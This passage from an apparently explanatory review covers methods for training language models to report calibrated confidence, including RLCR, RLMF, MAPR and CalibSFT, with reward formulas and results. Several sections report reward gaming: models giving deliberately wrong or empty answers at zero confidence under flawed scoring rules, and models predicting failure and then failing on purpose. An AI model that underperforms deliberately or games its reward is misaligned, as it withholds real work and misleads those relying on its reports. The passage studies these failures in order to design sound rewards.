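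On TriviaQA, the trained model did slightly better than the ten samples. This is possible because ten samples give only a rough estimate of how much a model's answers vary, and a model that learns the general pattern behind many rough estimates can be more accurate than any one of them. The pattern could be something in the model's own state or a set of topics on which its answers tend to vary.

Llama's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.73 on MMLU-PRO and from 0.62 to 0.83 on GSM8K, but hardly moved on TriviaQA (0.73 to 0.74).

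The researchers then trained GPT-4.1-mini on all three sets together and tested it on three it had never seen, about common misconceptions, medicine and law. AUROC rose by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 on the subjects it had trained on. ECE improved for medicine and law but got worse for misconceptions, from 0.10 to 0.18. The conversion table is a likely cause, because it came from questions that the model mostly got wrong. The model is right on about 80% of the misconception questions, so the same level of self-consistency should convert to higher confidence there.

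Training on a single subject transferred poorly to the other. After fine-tuning on trivia alone, the model's AUROC on arithmetic reached only 0.63, compared with 0.76 with arithmetic training. Its accuracy on arithmetic also fell from 21% to 6%. Fine-tuning on arithmetic alone lowered its AUROC on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71.

### Rating one question and choosing between two

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models on a task without numerical confidence ratings. The model sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both. In the training examples, the correct pick is the question with the higher self-consistency. The researchers measured how often the model picked the question with the higher self-consistency. They also measured how often it picked the question it went on to get right, counting only pairs with one right and one wrong answer.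 Both scores work like AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

Training on this task also improved GPT-4.1-mini's scores. On familiar subjects, its score for self-consistency rose by 0.12 and its score for correctness by 0.05. On the three unfamiliar subjects, the gains were 0.07 and 0.05.

On the unfamiliar subjects, training GPT-4.1-mini on one task didn't help with the other, though it should have if the model used one internal estimate of its confidence for both. Training it to choose between questions changed the AUROC of its stated confidence by −0.02, and training it to state confidence changed its two choice scores by −0.02 and 0.00. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as "distinct metacognitive routines".

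These figures come from a severe test, because it changes the task and the subject at the same time. On familiar subjects, practice at choosing improved stated confidence a little, raising its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60 on MMLU-PRO and by 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two sets. These gains are far smaller than the 0.11 to 0.24 from practice at stating confidence on the same three sets, and Llama showed no consistent transfer even on familiar subjects.

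The lack of transfer doesn't prove that the model has two separate sources of confidence. Before any training, GPT-4.1-mini picked the arithmetic problem it would get right in 75% of the scored pairs, while its stated confidence on arithmetic was close to useless (AUROC 0.53). Choosing was somewhat easier because the two questions in a scored pair always differed in self-consistency. Even so, the untrained model evidently had information about its chances that affected its choices but was missing from its stated confidence, much like the information Zhu and colleagues extracted from activations. Fine-tuning may mainly connect that information to one form of answer, and the connection could fail to carry over to another form even if both drew on the same source.

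Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together gave broader gains. On the unfamiliar subjects, its AUROC was 0.03 higher and its ECE 0.04 lower than after training on stated confidence alone. Its score for picking the more self-consistent question was 0.73, compared with 0.67 after training on choices alone. Llama's stated confidence improved by similar amounts, but its picks got worse, falling from 0.69 to 0.66. The joint training presumably used about twice as many examples, which may account for some of the benefit.

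### Reporting consistency or reporting accuracy

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues left out the third step of the recipe and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its self-consistency directly, so that eight matching answers out of ten became a confidence of 0.8 instead of 0.35. Discrimination barely changed, but calibration became much worse.

| | AUROC, with conversion | AUROC, without | ECE, with conversion | ECE, without |
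|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. As long as accuracy rises with self-consistency, converting self-consistency into accuracy changes the values but not their order. The model therefore learned which answers to doubt entirely from its own consistency, and the answer key only set the scale of the confidence values.

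The two versions reflect different ideas of an honest confidence report. A report is faithful if it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer, and factually calibrated if it matches how often such answers are right. Eikema and colleagues (2025) train models for faithfulness without an answer key, building on a definition by Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024).

The difference matters most for misconceptions. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer all ten times. The faithful report is 100%. The calibrated report is lower because some unanimous answers are wrong, but it is the same whether the unanimous answer is right or wrong. Neither report singles out the misconception. A model trained on self-consistency can learn to flag questions it answers inconsistently, but this target can't teach it which of its consistent answers are wrong.

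Calibration is more useful to a person deciding whether to trust an answer. Faithfulness has an advantage for studying self-knowledge, because whether a report is faithful depends only on the model and not on outside facts such as where Henry I was born. However, it assumes that agreement between separate attempts measures confidence. Researchers make this assumption because they can count agreement but can't measure a model's confidence directly.

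### Judging one's own confidence reports

The recipe above measures self-consistency before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then changes the model, so the finished model has learned to report the self-consistency of its earlier version. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by sampling new answers from the current model at every step.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to report how consistent its answers are, using a method they call RLMF. The model makes 32 attempts at each question and attaches a confidence $c$ to every sentence it writes. A second model checks each sentence against other attempts, and the degree of agreement becomes the sentence's measured confidence $g$. The main reward is the average of $1-(c-g)^2$ over the sentences, which is highest when stated and measured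 confidence match. It has twelve times the weight of the reward for a right answer. Smaller rewards cover factual calibration and correct formatting.

RLMF then asks the model to judge its own reports. In a separate prompt, the model sees the question and its own response, and rates from 0 to 1 how confident it is that the stated confidence matches its true internal confidence. Call this rating $F_{\text{pred}}$. The true value, $F_{\text{gold}}$, is the share of sentences in which $c$ lies within 0.1 of $g$. The self-judgment score is

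$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

As in DeepSeek's method, training strengthens attempts that do better than the average for their group, though here without dividing by the standard deviation. Let $f$ be the weighted reward for faithfulness and $o$ the sum of the other weighted rewards, with bars for group averages. The learning signal for an attempt is

$$A = (o-\bar{o}) + \begin{cases}(f-\bar{f})(1+Z) & \text{if } f>\bar{f}\\ f-\bar{f} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

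Suppose an attempt consists of one sentence with a stated confidence of 0.85 and a measured confidence of 0.80. Its faithfulness reward is $12 \times (1-0.05^2) = 11.97$, which is 1.47 above the group's average if that average is 10.5. The stated confidence is within 0.1 of the measured one, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 1. If the model rates its own report at 0.9, $Z$ is 0.99 and the faithfulness part of the signal grows to 1.47 × 1.99 = 2.93. If it rates the same report at 0.2, $Z$ is 0.36 and that part is 2.00. An attempt with a stated confidence of 0.95 and a measured confidence of 0.40 earns a reward of 8.37, so its signal is −2.13 regardless of how the model rates its own report.

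An accurate self-judgment therefore works as a bonus on reports that are already good. The training signal applies only to the original response, so the model practices writing responses that it judges accurately but gets no direct practice at judging.

RLMF's reported gain of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning is in faithfulness, not accuracy. The measure averages $1-|c-g|$ evenly over the range of the model's measured confidence, so a model can't score well just by being sure of most things. Perfect faithfulness scores 1, and constant or random confidence scores about 0.5. The standard training uses the same rewards without the $Z$ bonus.

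| Average faithfulness over ten sets of questions | Untrained | Standard training | RLMF | Relative gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 9% |

The 63% comes from the one model that standard training made slightly less faithful. That model scored 0.75 on PopQA, the trivia questions used for the training, but 0.20 on a test of spotting hallucinations. Liu and colleagues also mention that standard training often produced gibberish after an unclosed formatting tag, which RLMF largely prevented. For this model, the bonus seems to have stabilized training. The 9% in the other three models is a better estimate of what the bonus normally adds.

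Greater faithfulness did not reliably bring confidence closer to accuracy. Liu and colleagues computed a Brier score between measured confidence and correctness. Compared with standard training, the score improved in two models and worsened in the other two.

The paper also reports that the average self-judgment score $Z$ rose during training, and interprets this as a sign of better metacognitive monitoring. A simpler explanation is that training makes the confidence reports more faithful, which moves $F_{\text{gold}}$ towards 1. The $Z$ of a model that rated every one of its responses at 0.95 would then rise too, even if the model couldn't tell faithful reports from unfaithful ones. Measuring how well the model makes that distinction would be more convincing.

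### Predicting success, length and method

The models in both studies answered without a reasoning trace, and Liu and colleagues deliberately switched off Qwen's thinking mode. *Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models* (Kim, Jang and Yang, 2026) applies the idea to models that reason at length. Its method is called MAPR, and an earlier version was called MASA.

MAPR adds a forecasting task to ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model makes 16 attempts to solve a problem and earns the usual reward for right answers. In eight separate runs, it gets the same problem but is told to predict how often it will succeed, how long a correct solution will be, and which mathematical concepts the solution will use. MAPR then scores these predictions against the 16 attempts.

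Each forecast earns the average of three rewards. The success-rate reward is $0.01^{|p-\hat{p}|}$, where $p$ is the actual share of successful attempts and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted share, which the model gives in eighths. If 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, a prediction of 6/8 earns 1, a prediction of 7/8 earns 0.56, and a prediction of 8/8 earns 0.32. The length reward is 1 if the predicted length falls between the lengths of the shortest and longest correct attempts, and 0 otherwise. The concept reward is the share of predicted concepts that occur in more correct attempts than incorrect ones. Concepts already named in the problem don't count.

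Kim and colleagues mainly ask whether forecasting makes models better at mathematics, and it appears to. Average accuracy over six sets of problems rose from 42.5% with standard training to 49.5% with MAPR for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 51.2% to 55.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one, and from 56.8% to 60.6% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The 83% gain in the paper's abstract is the smallest model's relative improvement on the 2025 AIME, from 11.8% to 21.6%. On tests of logic, science and programming, the largest model gained about one percentage point or less.

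The forecasts can also speed up training. As with DeepSeek's training, a problem that a model always or never solves produces no learning signal. In one variant of MAPR, the model forecasts first and skips a problem if it consistently predicts that it will always or never succeed. It also abandons attempts that run well past the predicted length. This variant reached the accuracy of standard training 1.28 times as fast.

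The evidence that the models learned to estimate their own abilities is weaker. Under standard training, the 8-billion-parameter model kept predicting success rates above 80% while its actual rate was far lower. With MAPR, its average prediction fell sharply over the first 80 steps and then matched the actual average. This shows calibration only on average across problems. The length forecasts give more evidence about individual problems, because the lengths of correct attempts centred on the forecast, while wrong attempts tended to run longer.

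Kim and colleagues argue that better self-prediction directly improves performance. They compared saved versions of the model from different points in training and found that accuracy rose more steeply with the forecasting reward than with the number of training steps. But accuracy and the forecasting reward both improve during training, so the comparison can't show that one causes the other.

Another possibility is that the reward for concepts teaches the model mathematics. It favours concepts that distinguish right attempts from wrong ones, and such concepts contain information about how to solve problems. In one experiment, the researchers took high-scoring concepts from a MAPR model and gave them as hints to a model with standard training. Its average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 54.1%, more than halfway to MAPR's 55.7%. The hints had an unfair advantage because the researchers used the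 scores to select them. Even so, much of MAPR's benefit could come from the model knowing which methods work, and little from knowing its own success rate.

The benefit can also depend on the value of a constant in the success-rate reward. When Kim and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.005, the smallest model's average fell to 43.7%, barely above standard training, but the change made almost no difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

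### What such a target can teach

A target taken from a model's own answers at least reflects that model's behaviour, including oddities such as Apertus's trouble with English mathematics problems. The target's level of detail also matters, because a target shared by many questions can teach a model only which types of question it tends to get wrong. Steyvers and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who gave every question in a subtask the same target confidence.

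With a target for each question, the model can learn more than a rule like the one about obscure birthdays and capitals. But it could still learn only that kind of rule, which an observer could learn from the same records. MAPR seems especially vulnerable to this because the model forecasts from the text of the problem alone. However, it first reasons for an average of about 2,300 tokens, roughly a third of the length of a full solution, which is enough to try part of the problem and see how it goes.

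The methods also differ in whether the target confidence can vary between attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers "Lisbon" eight times and "Porto" twice. Steyvers and colleagues' method produces one training example, "Lisbon" with the confidence for 8 out of 10, which doesn't teach the model to be less sure when it answers "Porto". In RLMF, an attempt that ends in "Porto" has a measured confidence of about 0.2, and the model loses reward if it states 0.8. RLMF therefore encourages the model to consider the answer it has just given. The model could still do this by judging whether "Porto" is a plausible answer, as any reader might.

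Testing a model on new subjects is a partial test of whether it learned to read its own state or learned which questions are hard. Skill at reading its own state should work on any subject, while knowledge of which questions are hard should help mainly on questions similar to the training data. GPT-4.1-mini kept less than a third of its gain in AUROC when the subject changed, which suggests that much of what it learned was specific to the training subjects.

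RLMF looks far more general, but some of that generality may come from an earlier training stage. Liu and colleagues stress that the reinforcement learning used only PopQA, and that the models were then faithful on competition mathematics and science exams. But they had first fine-tuned each model on 1,800 example responses, drawn from all ten sets of questions used in the evaluation and labeled with the measured confidence of every sentence. This stage was meant to teach the output format, but it also gave the models examples of faithful confidence on each kind of question. Without it, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness was about 0.69 instead of 0.83. Llama's fell by only a few hundredths, so the evidence that RLMF generalizes is stronger for Llama.

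Another problem with training answers and self-reports together is that a model can make its reports accurate by changing how it answers, most simply by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. When Liu and colleagues removed the faithfulness reward and gave its weight to the self-judgment score, Llama's accuracy fell from 31% to 21%, whereas RLMF raised it to 41%. MAPR is less exposed because it doesn't reward attempts at solving a problem for being predictable.

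In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. Their training rewards both correct answers and accurate self-reports, so the model doesn't benefit from failing on purpose. Before training, a small Qwen model said it knew the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%.

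Park and colleagues point out that a model could achieve such an improvement by treating difficult-looking questions as unknown. To test this, they taught models a set of invented facts, then trained the self-reports on real trivia only. The models also became better at judging whether they knew the invented facts. Rules about which topics are hard offer little help with newly invented facts, as with the thousand newly taught birthdays.

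The result is evidence that the models use something internal, though it may be cruder than knowing what they know. Training on an invented story could make its names familiar to a model, which would raise the model's confidence even about details it never learned. Comparing its confidence on questions about the same invented characters, some with answers in the training text and some without, would help show whether that confidence reflects familiar names or knowledge of the answers.

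## Rewarding accurate confidence in reinforcement learning

To train a model on its own self-consistency or success rate, researchers must first measure that rate and then teach the model to state it. Reinforcement learning is more direct, because the model states a confidence with each answer and is rewarded according to how well that confidence matched the outcome. Researchers don't need to know the model's true chance of being right, because with a suitable reward, the model earns the most on average by reporting its honest estimate. Damani and colleagues applied this idea to reasoning models in 2025 in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

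### Why honest confidence earns the most

In RLCR the model reasons, gives an answer, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

The reward gives the usual one point for a right answer, then subtracts a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

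If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when $q=p$. Stating honest confidence therefore maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p^2$. With $p=0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A proper rule can still reward wrong answers. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model gets a perfect score if it gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. The added point for a right answer removes this incentive. If the model reports its true probability $p$ of being right, its expected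 reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The proof does not specify where the estimate of $p$ comes from. Suppose a model always gets half of its questions right and has a 20% chance of getting each of the others right. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, its best policy is to state 60% every time, for an average reward of 0.36. If it can tell them apart, it does best by stating 100% for the first kind and 20% for the second, which raises the average to 0.52. RLCR thus rewards discrimination as well as calibration, whatever signal the model uses to distinguish the questions.

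### Rewards that favour wrong answers

Another proper scoring rule, the log score, charges $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. It looks like an equally good penalty, but combined with one point for a right answer it gives an honest model an expected reward of

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, while one that is certain to be wrong earns 0, so the model would get a higher reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. Doubling the Brier penalty causes a milder form of the same problem.

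| Chance of being right | RLCR | Log penalty | Doubled Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

An honest attempt earns more expected reward than a deliberate failure only if its chance of success exceeds about 65% with the log penalty, or 50% with the doubled Brier penalty.

Damani and colleagues showed the problem in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model trained with the log penalty gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never right. The RLCR model kept guessing, was right 34% of the time, and had an ECE of 0.02.

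Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards never favor an answer that is less likely to be right. They let the reward be any function $f(c)$ of the confidence $c$ for a right answer and any function $g(c)$ for a wrong one. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected reward for honestly reporting a success probability $p$ changes with $p$ at the rate $f(p)-g(p)$. If a wrong answer ever earns more than a right one at the same confidence, there is a range in which a less likely answer has a higher expected reward. In a sensible scheme $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, so it is enough to check that $f(0) \ge g(0)$. RLCR just passes, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at 0% confidence. The version with the doubled penalty fails, because a right answer at 0% confidence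 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

Tan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources. They had randomly removed two sources from each question, sometimes including ones the model needed. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
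| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy. The doubled penalty reduced the number of right answers by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. To give up selectively in this way, a model needs some signal of which questions it is likely to fail, so the cheating is evidence of a kind of monitoring. But the signal need not be internal, since a missing source is visible in the prompt.

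How much a model exploits a bad reward also depends on the questions. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards drove accuracy to about zero. On an easier set, the doubled penalty did almost no damage. Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they used the log penalty to train the larger Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR, and its AUROC, which measures discrimination, was almost the same (0.68 compared with 0.69).

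Some rewards pass Tan and colleagues' test but punish errors in one direction more than the other. Models trained with them mostly became either more or less confident overall, as the theory predicts. Such a shift alters calibration but need not change AUROC.

### What RLCR achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with 32 attempts at each. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two needed for the answer and another third lacked both, so low confidence was often appropriate. They tested the model on ordinary HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, and on six other sets of tasks covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

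The comparison model was rewarded only for correct answers. Damani and colleagues measured its confidence in three ways: the number it stated when asked, the output of a separate classifier, and the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
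| Answer-only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer-only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Answer-only, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. AUROC was 0.69, so the model had learned more than its average score. The more impressive result is that AUROC on new tasks rose from 0.54 to 0.68, although the model had trained only on HotpotQA. This figure is an average of six AUROCs, one for each set of questions, so a model can't raise it merely by learning that obscure trivia is harder than school arithmetic. Calibration transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.21 on the new tasks, which is still a large error.

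Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to write an analysis. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, while the answer-only model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when they told it to write one.

### What the comparisons imply about self-knowledge

The classifier is an outside observer. It started as a copy of Qwen2.5-7B and learned to predict whether another model's answer was right, given the question and that model's written reasoning and answer. On HotpotQA it reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for RLCR, so any advantage RLCR gets from privileged access is small.

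On new tasks the gap is much wider, at 0.68 to 0.58. Damani and colleagues offer three possible explanations. RLCR's confidence may benefit from the internal representations that produced the answer, from the written analysis, whereas the classifier gives its verdict immediately, or from reinforcement learning, which forces the confidence to keep up with a model that is improving. Only the first would support the conclusion that self-knowledge transfers to new subjects while an observer's knowledge of which questions are hard doesn't. RLCR and the classifier also judged different answers, because the classifier assessed those of the answer-only model. A fairer observer would learn by reinforcement learning, write its own analysis, and judge the RLCR model's answers.

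A good reader may be able to work out everything in the written analysis from the solution alone. Damani and colleagues trained new classifiers on the RLCR model's output, with its stated confidence deleted, and compared them with classifiers trained on the answer-only model's output. Small classifiers did better with the analysis, but the largest did about equally well without it, presumably because it could detect the weak points in the solution directly.

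Answer probability comes directly from the model's computation and needs no training in confidence, yet it separated right from wrong HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's reports did, at 0.72. Its values were far too high, because the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and is then nearly certain to write it down. It also did much worse on new tasks. But within HotpotQA, RLCR's reports were well calibrated while carrying only a fairly ordinary amount of information about which answers were right.

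Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large collection of mathematics problems. The classifiers outperformed RLCR on familiar problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR's analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps, so the team tried fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before applying RLCR. This version matched the classifiers at 0.78, and on new tasks it reached 0.66, compared with 0.55 to 0.57 for the classifiers. However, it often found the right answer to a non-mathematical question and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer slot. Adding a warning to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

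Another experiment comes close to the repeated-attempt test, which checks whether a model is more confident in its successful attempts at a question than in its failed ones. Damani and colleagues sampled 16 complete attempts at each question, and separately 16 analyses of a single fixed answer. Confidence varied more across the complete attempts, so the model's reported confidence depends on the attempt as well as the question. The test also requires confidence to be higher on the successful attempts, and the variation alone doesn't show that it was.

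They also added up the confidence the model gave to competing answers. If it gives 80% to "Lisbon" in one attempt and 70% to "Porto" in another, the total is an impossible 150%, and the model is partly just giving high confidence to whatever it wrote. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%. On new tasks they were often higher, though less so than for the answer-only model.

### A model that almost never reports low confidence

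Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that this is a serious obstacle to training accurate confidence. When they asked three recent reasoning models to solve mathematics problems and state their confidence, fewer than 5% of the reports were below 50%. The reports clustered on a few high values, whether the answers were right or wrong.

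The researchers then trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. Across RLCR and two other methods that reward accurate confidence, ECE fell as intended, from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from between 0.71 and 0.74 to between 0.64 and 0.68. The model was shifting its confidence reports from one common value to another, which corrected the average but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

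Wang and colleagues explain this with the mathematics of the training step. Suppose the model chooses among possible confidence values, and chooses value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$. Behind each probability is an adjustable score, the logit $\eta_i$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$, and $J$ the average reward over all the values the model might state. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

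Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a better confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states that value. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 cases out of 100 and 30% in the remaining one, the push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. In the first case, a group of eight attempts has only an 8% chance of including a report of 30%, and without one there is nothing for the reward to reinforce.

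The argument shows only that learning will be slow. Given enough training, the rare value would eventually spread, but in practice the number of training steps is limited, and the models kept using only a handful of values throughout.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and every answer receives the target confidence

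$$c^* = 0.5\,s+0.5\,z$$

where $s$ is the share of the 50 answers that are right and $z$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question with a 60% success rate, right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, but the two kinds of answer are 50 points apart. The researchers then picked equal numbers of examples for each of 100 confidence values, so that the model practised the whole scale. It learned the confidence from all the examples but the reasoning only from those with right answers, to avoid imitating mistakes.

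| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT improved AUROC on both kinds of task for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. But CalibSFT alone made discrimination on new tasks worse, so the part that generalized came from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on self-consistency similarly transferred poorly between subjects.

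A wide range of confidence values does not help by itself. In one comparison, fine-tuning without the equal numbers left the model using effectively three values instead of 30, yet its AUROC was slightly higher (0.82 versus 0.80). Three values are enough to separate right answers from wrong ones if the model assigns them well. The wider range is supposed to help later, by giving reinforcement learning more values to select from.

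In the table, AUROC fell while RLCR was training the model, but on the test problems it ended at 0.82, well above the 0.72 before training. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the two figures come from different mixtures of questions. Training used only questions that the model got right on some of its eight attempts and wrong on others. The test sets also include many questions that the model always or never solves, where recognising the question is enough to predict the result. A model that became better at telling solvable questions from unsolvable ones, but no better at telling right attempts from wrong ones, would produce this pattern.

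That explanation matters for self-monitoring because, if it is right, much of plain RLCR's gain would come from learning which questions the model can solve, which an observer could learn from the model's record. CalibSFT directly trains the model to distinguish between attempts, and AUROC stayed higher throughout training when it was used. In a smaller fine-tuning experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how much the target depended on the question's success rate and how much on whether the particular answer was right. An equal mixture gave an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics and 0.68 on new tasks, while the success rate alone gave 0.73 and 0.57. Using only whether the answer was right also did worse than the mixture, at 0.68 and 0.59, perhaps because targets of 0% and 100% are noisy estimates of an answer's chances.

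The starting model explains some of the difference from the original results. Qwen2.5-7B began with an AUROC near chance, and after RLCR it used the full range of confidence values, with many between 40% and 80%. When Damani and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 on HotpotQA, but from 0.59 to 0.71 on new tasks. RLCR therefore improves discrimination, but the size of the improvement varies greatly with the model and the questions.

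### A second confidence for the reasoning

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and RLCR rewards high confidence in it all the same. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two numbers, its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning and its confidence $c_a$ in the answer. They keep the RLCR reward for $c_a$ and subtract a further penalty:

$$\Omega=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{pos}}\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

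The two numbers should agree when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning should be low when the answer is wrong. The constants $\lambda_{\text{pos}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{neg}}$ set the strength of the penalty.

This changes what the model gains by reporting. If both constants equal $\lambda$ and an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the most profitable confidence in the answer is

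$$c_a=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}$$

which is a little below $p$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $p=0.6$, the model does best by stating 54% for the answer and 32% for the reasoning. RL-ARC thus gives up the exact honesty of RLCR for some deliberate caution. The ranking survives, because a more probable answer still gets a higher number, and so does the incentive to answer correctly. But the 32% is not an honest probability that the reasoning is sound. Nothing in the reward checks the reasoning, and both numbers depend only on the final answer.

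The table gives AUROC after training on mathematics. The separate estimator is another model that predicts whether the answer-only model's responses are right.

| | RLCR | RL-ARC | Separate estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, new tasks | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, new tasks | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

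Discrimination improved clearly in Qwen3-8B and barely in Qwen2.5-7B. In a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 0.80 to 0.81 on mathematics and stayed at 0.64 on new tasks. Calibration improved more consistently, with expected calibration error (ECE) on new tasks falling from 0.22 to 0.17 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.20 to 0.16 in Qwen2.5-7B. A reward that favours caution would lower ECE in any overconfident model, even one that hasn't learned to assess its reasoning.

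Lee and Lee also tested the two halves of the penalty separately on Qwen2.5-7B. Applying the penalty only after wrong answers gave the lowest ECE on new tasks, 0.15, with an AUROC of 0.53. Applying it only after right answers gave an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.21, about the same as RLCR. So in this model, nearly all of the benefit came from the half that lowers confidence.

As with RLCR's classifier, the separate estimator matched or beat RL-ARC on mathematics but did worse on new tasks. A separate estimator trained on one subject is evidently a weak baseline on others, so beating it there is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

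### Reading confidence from probabilities

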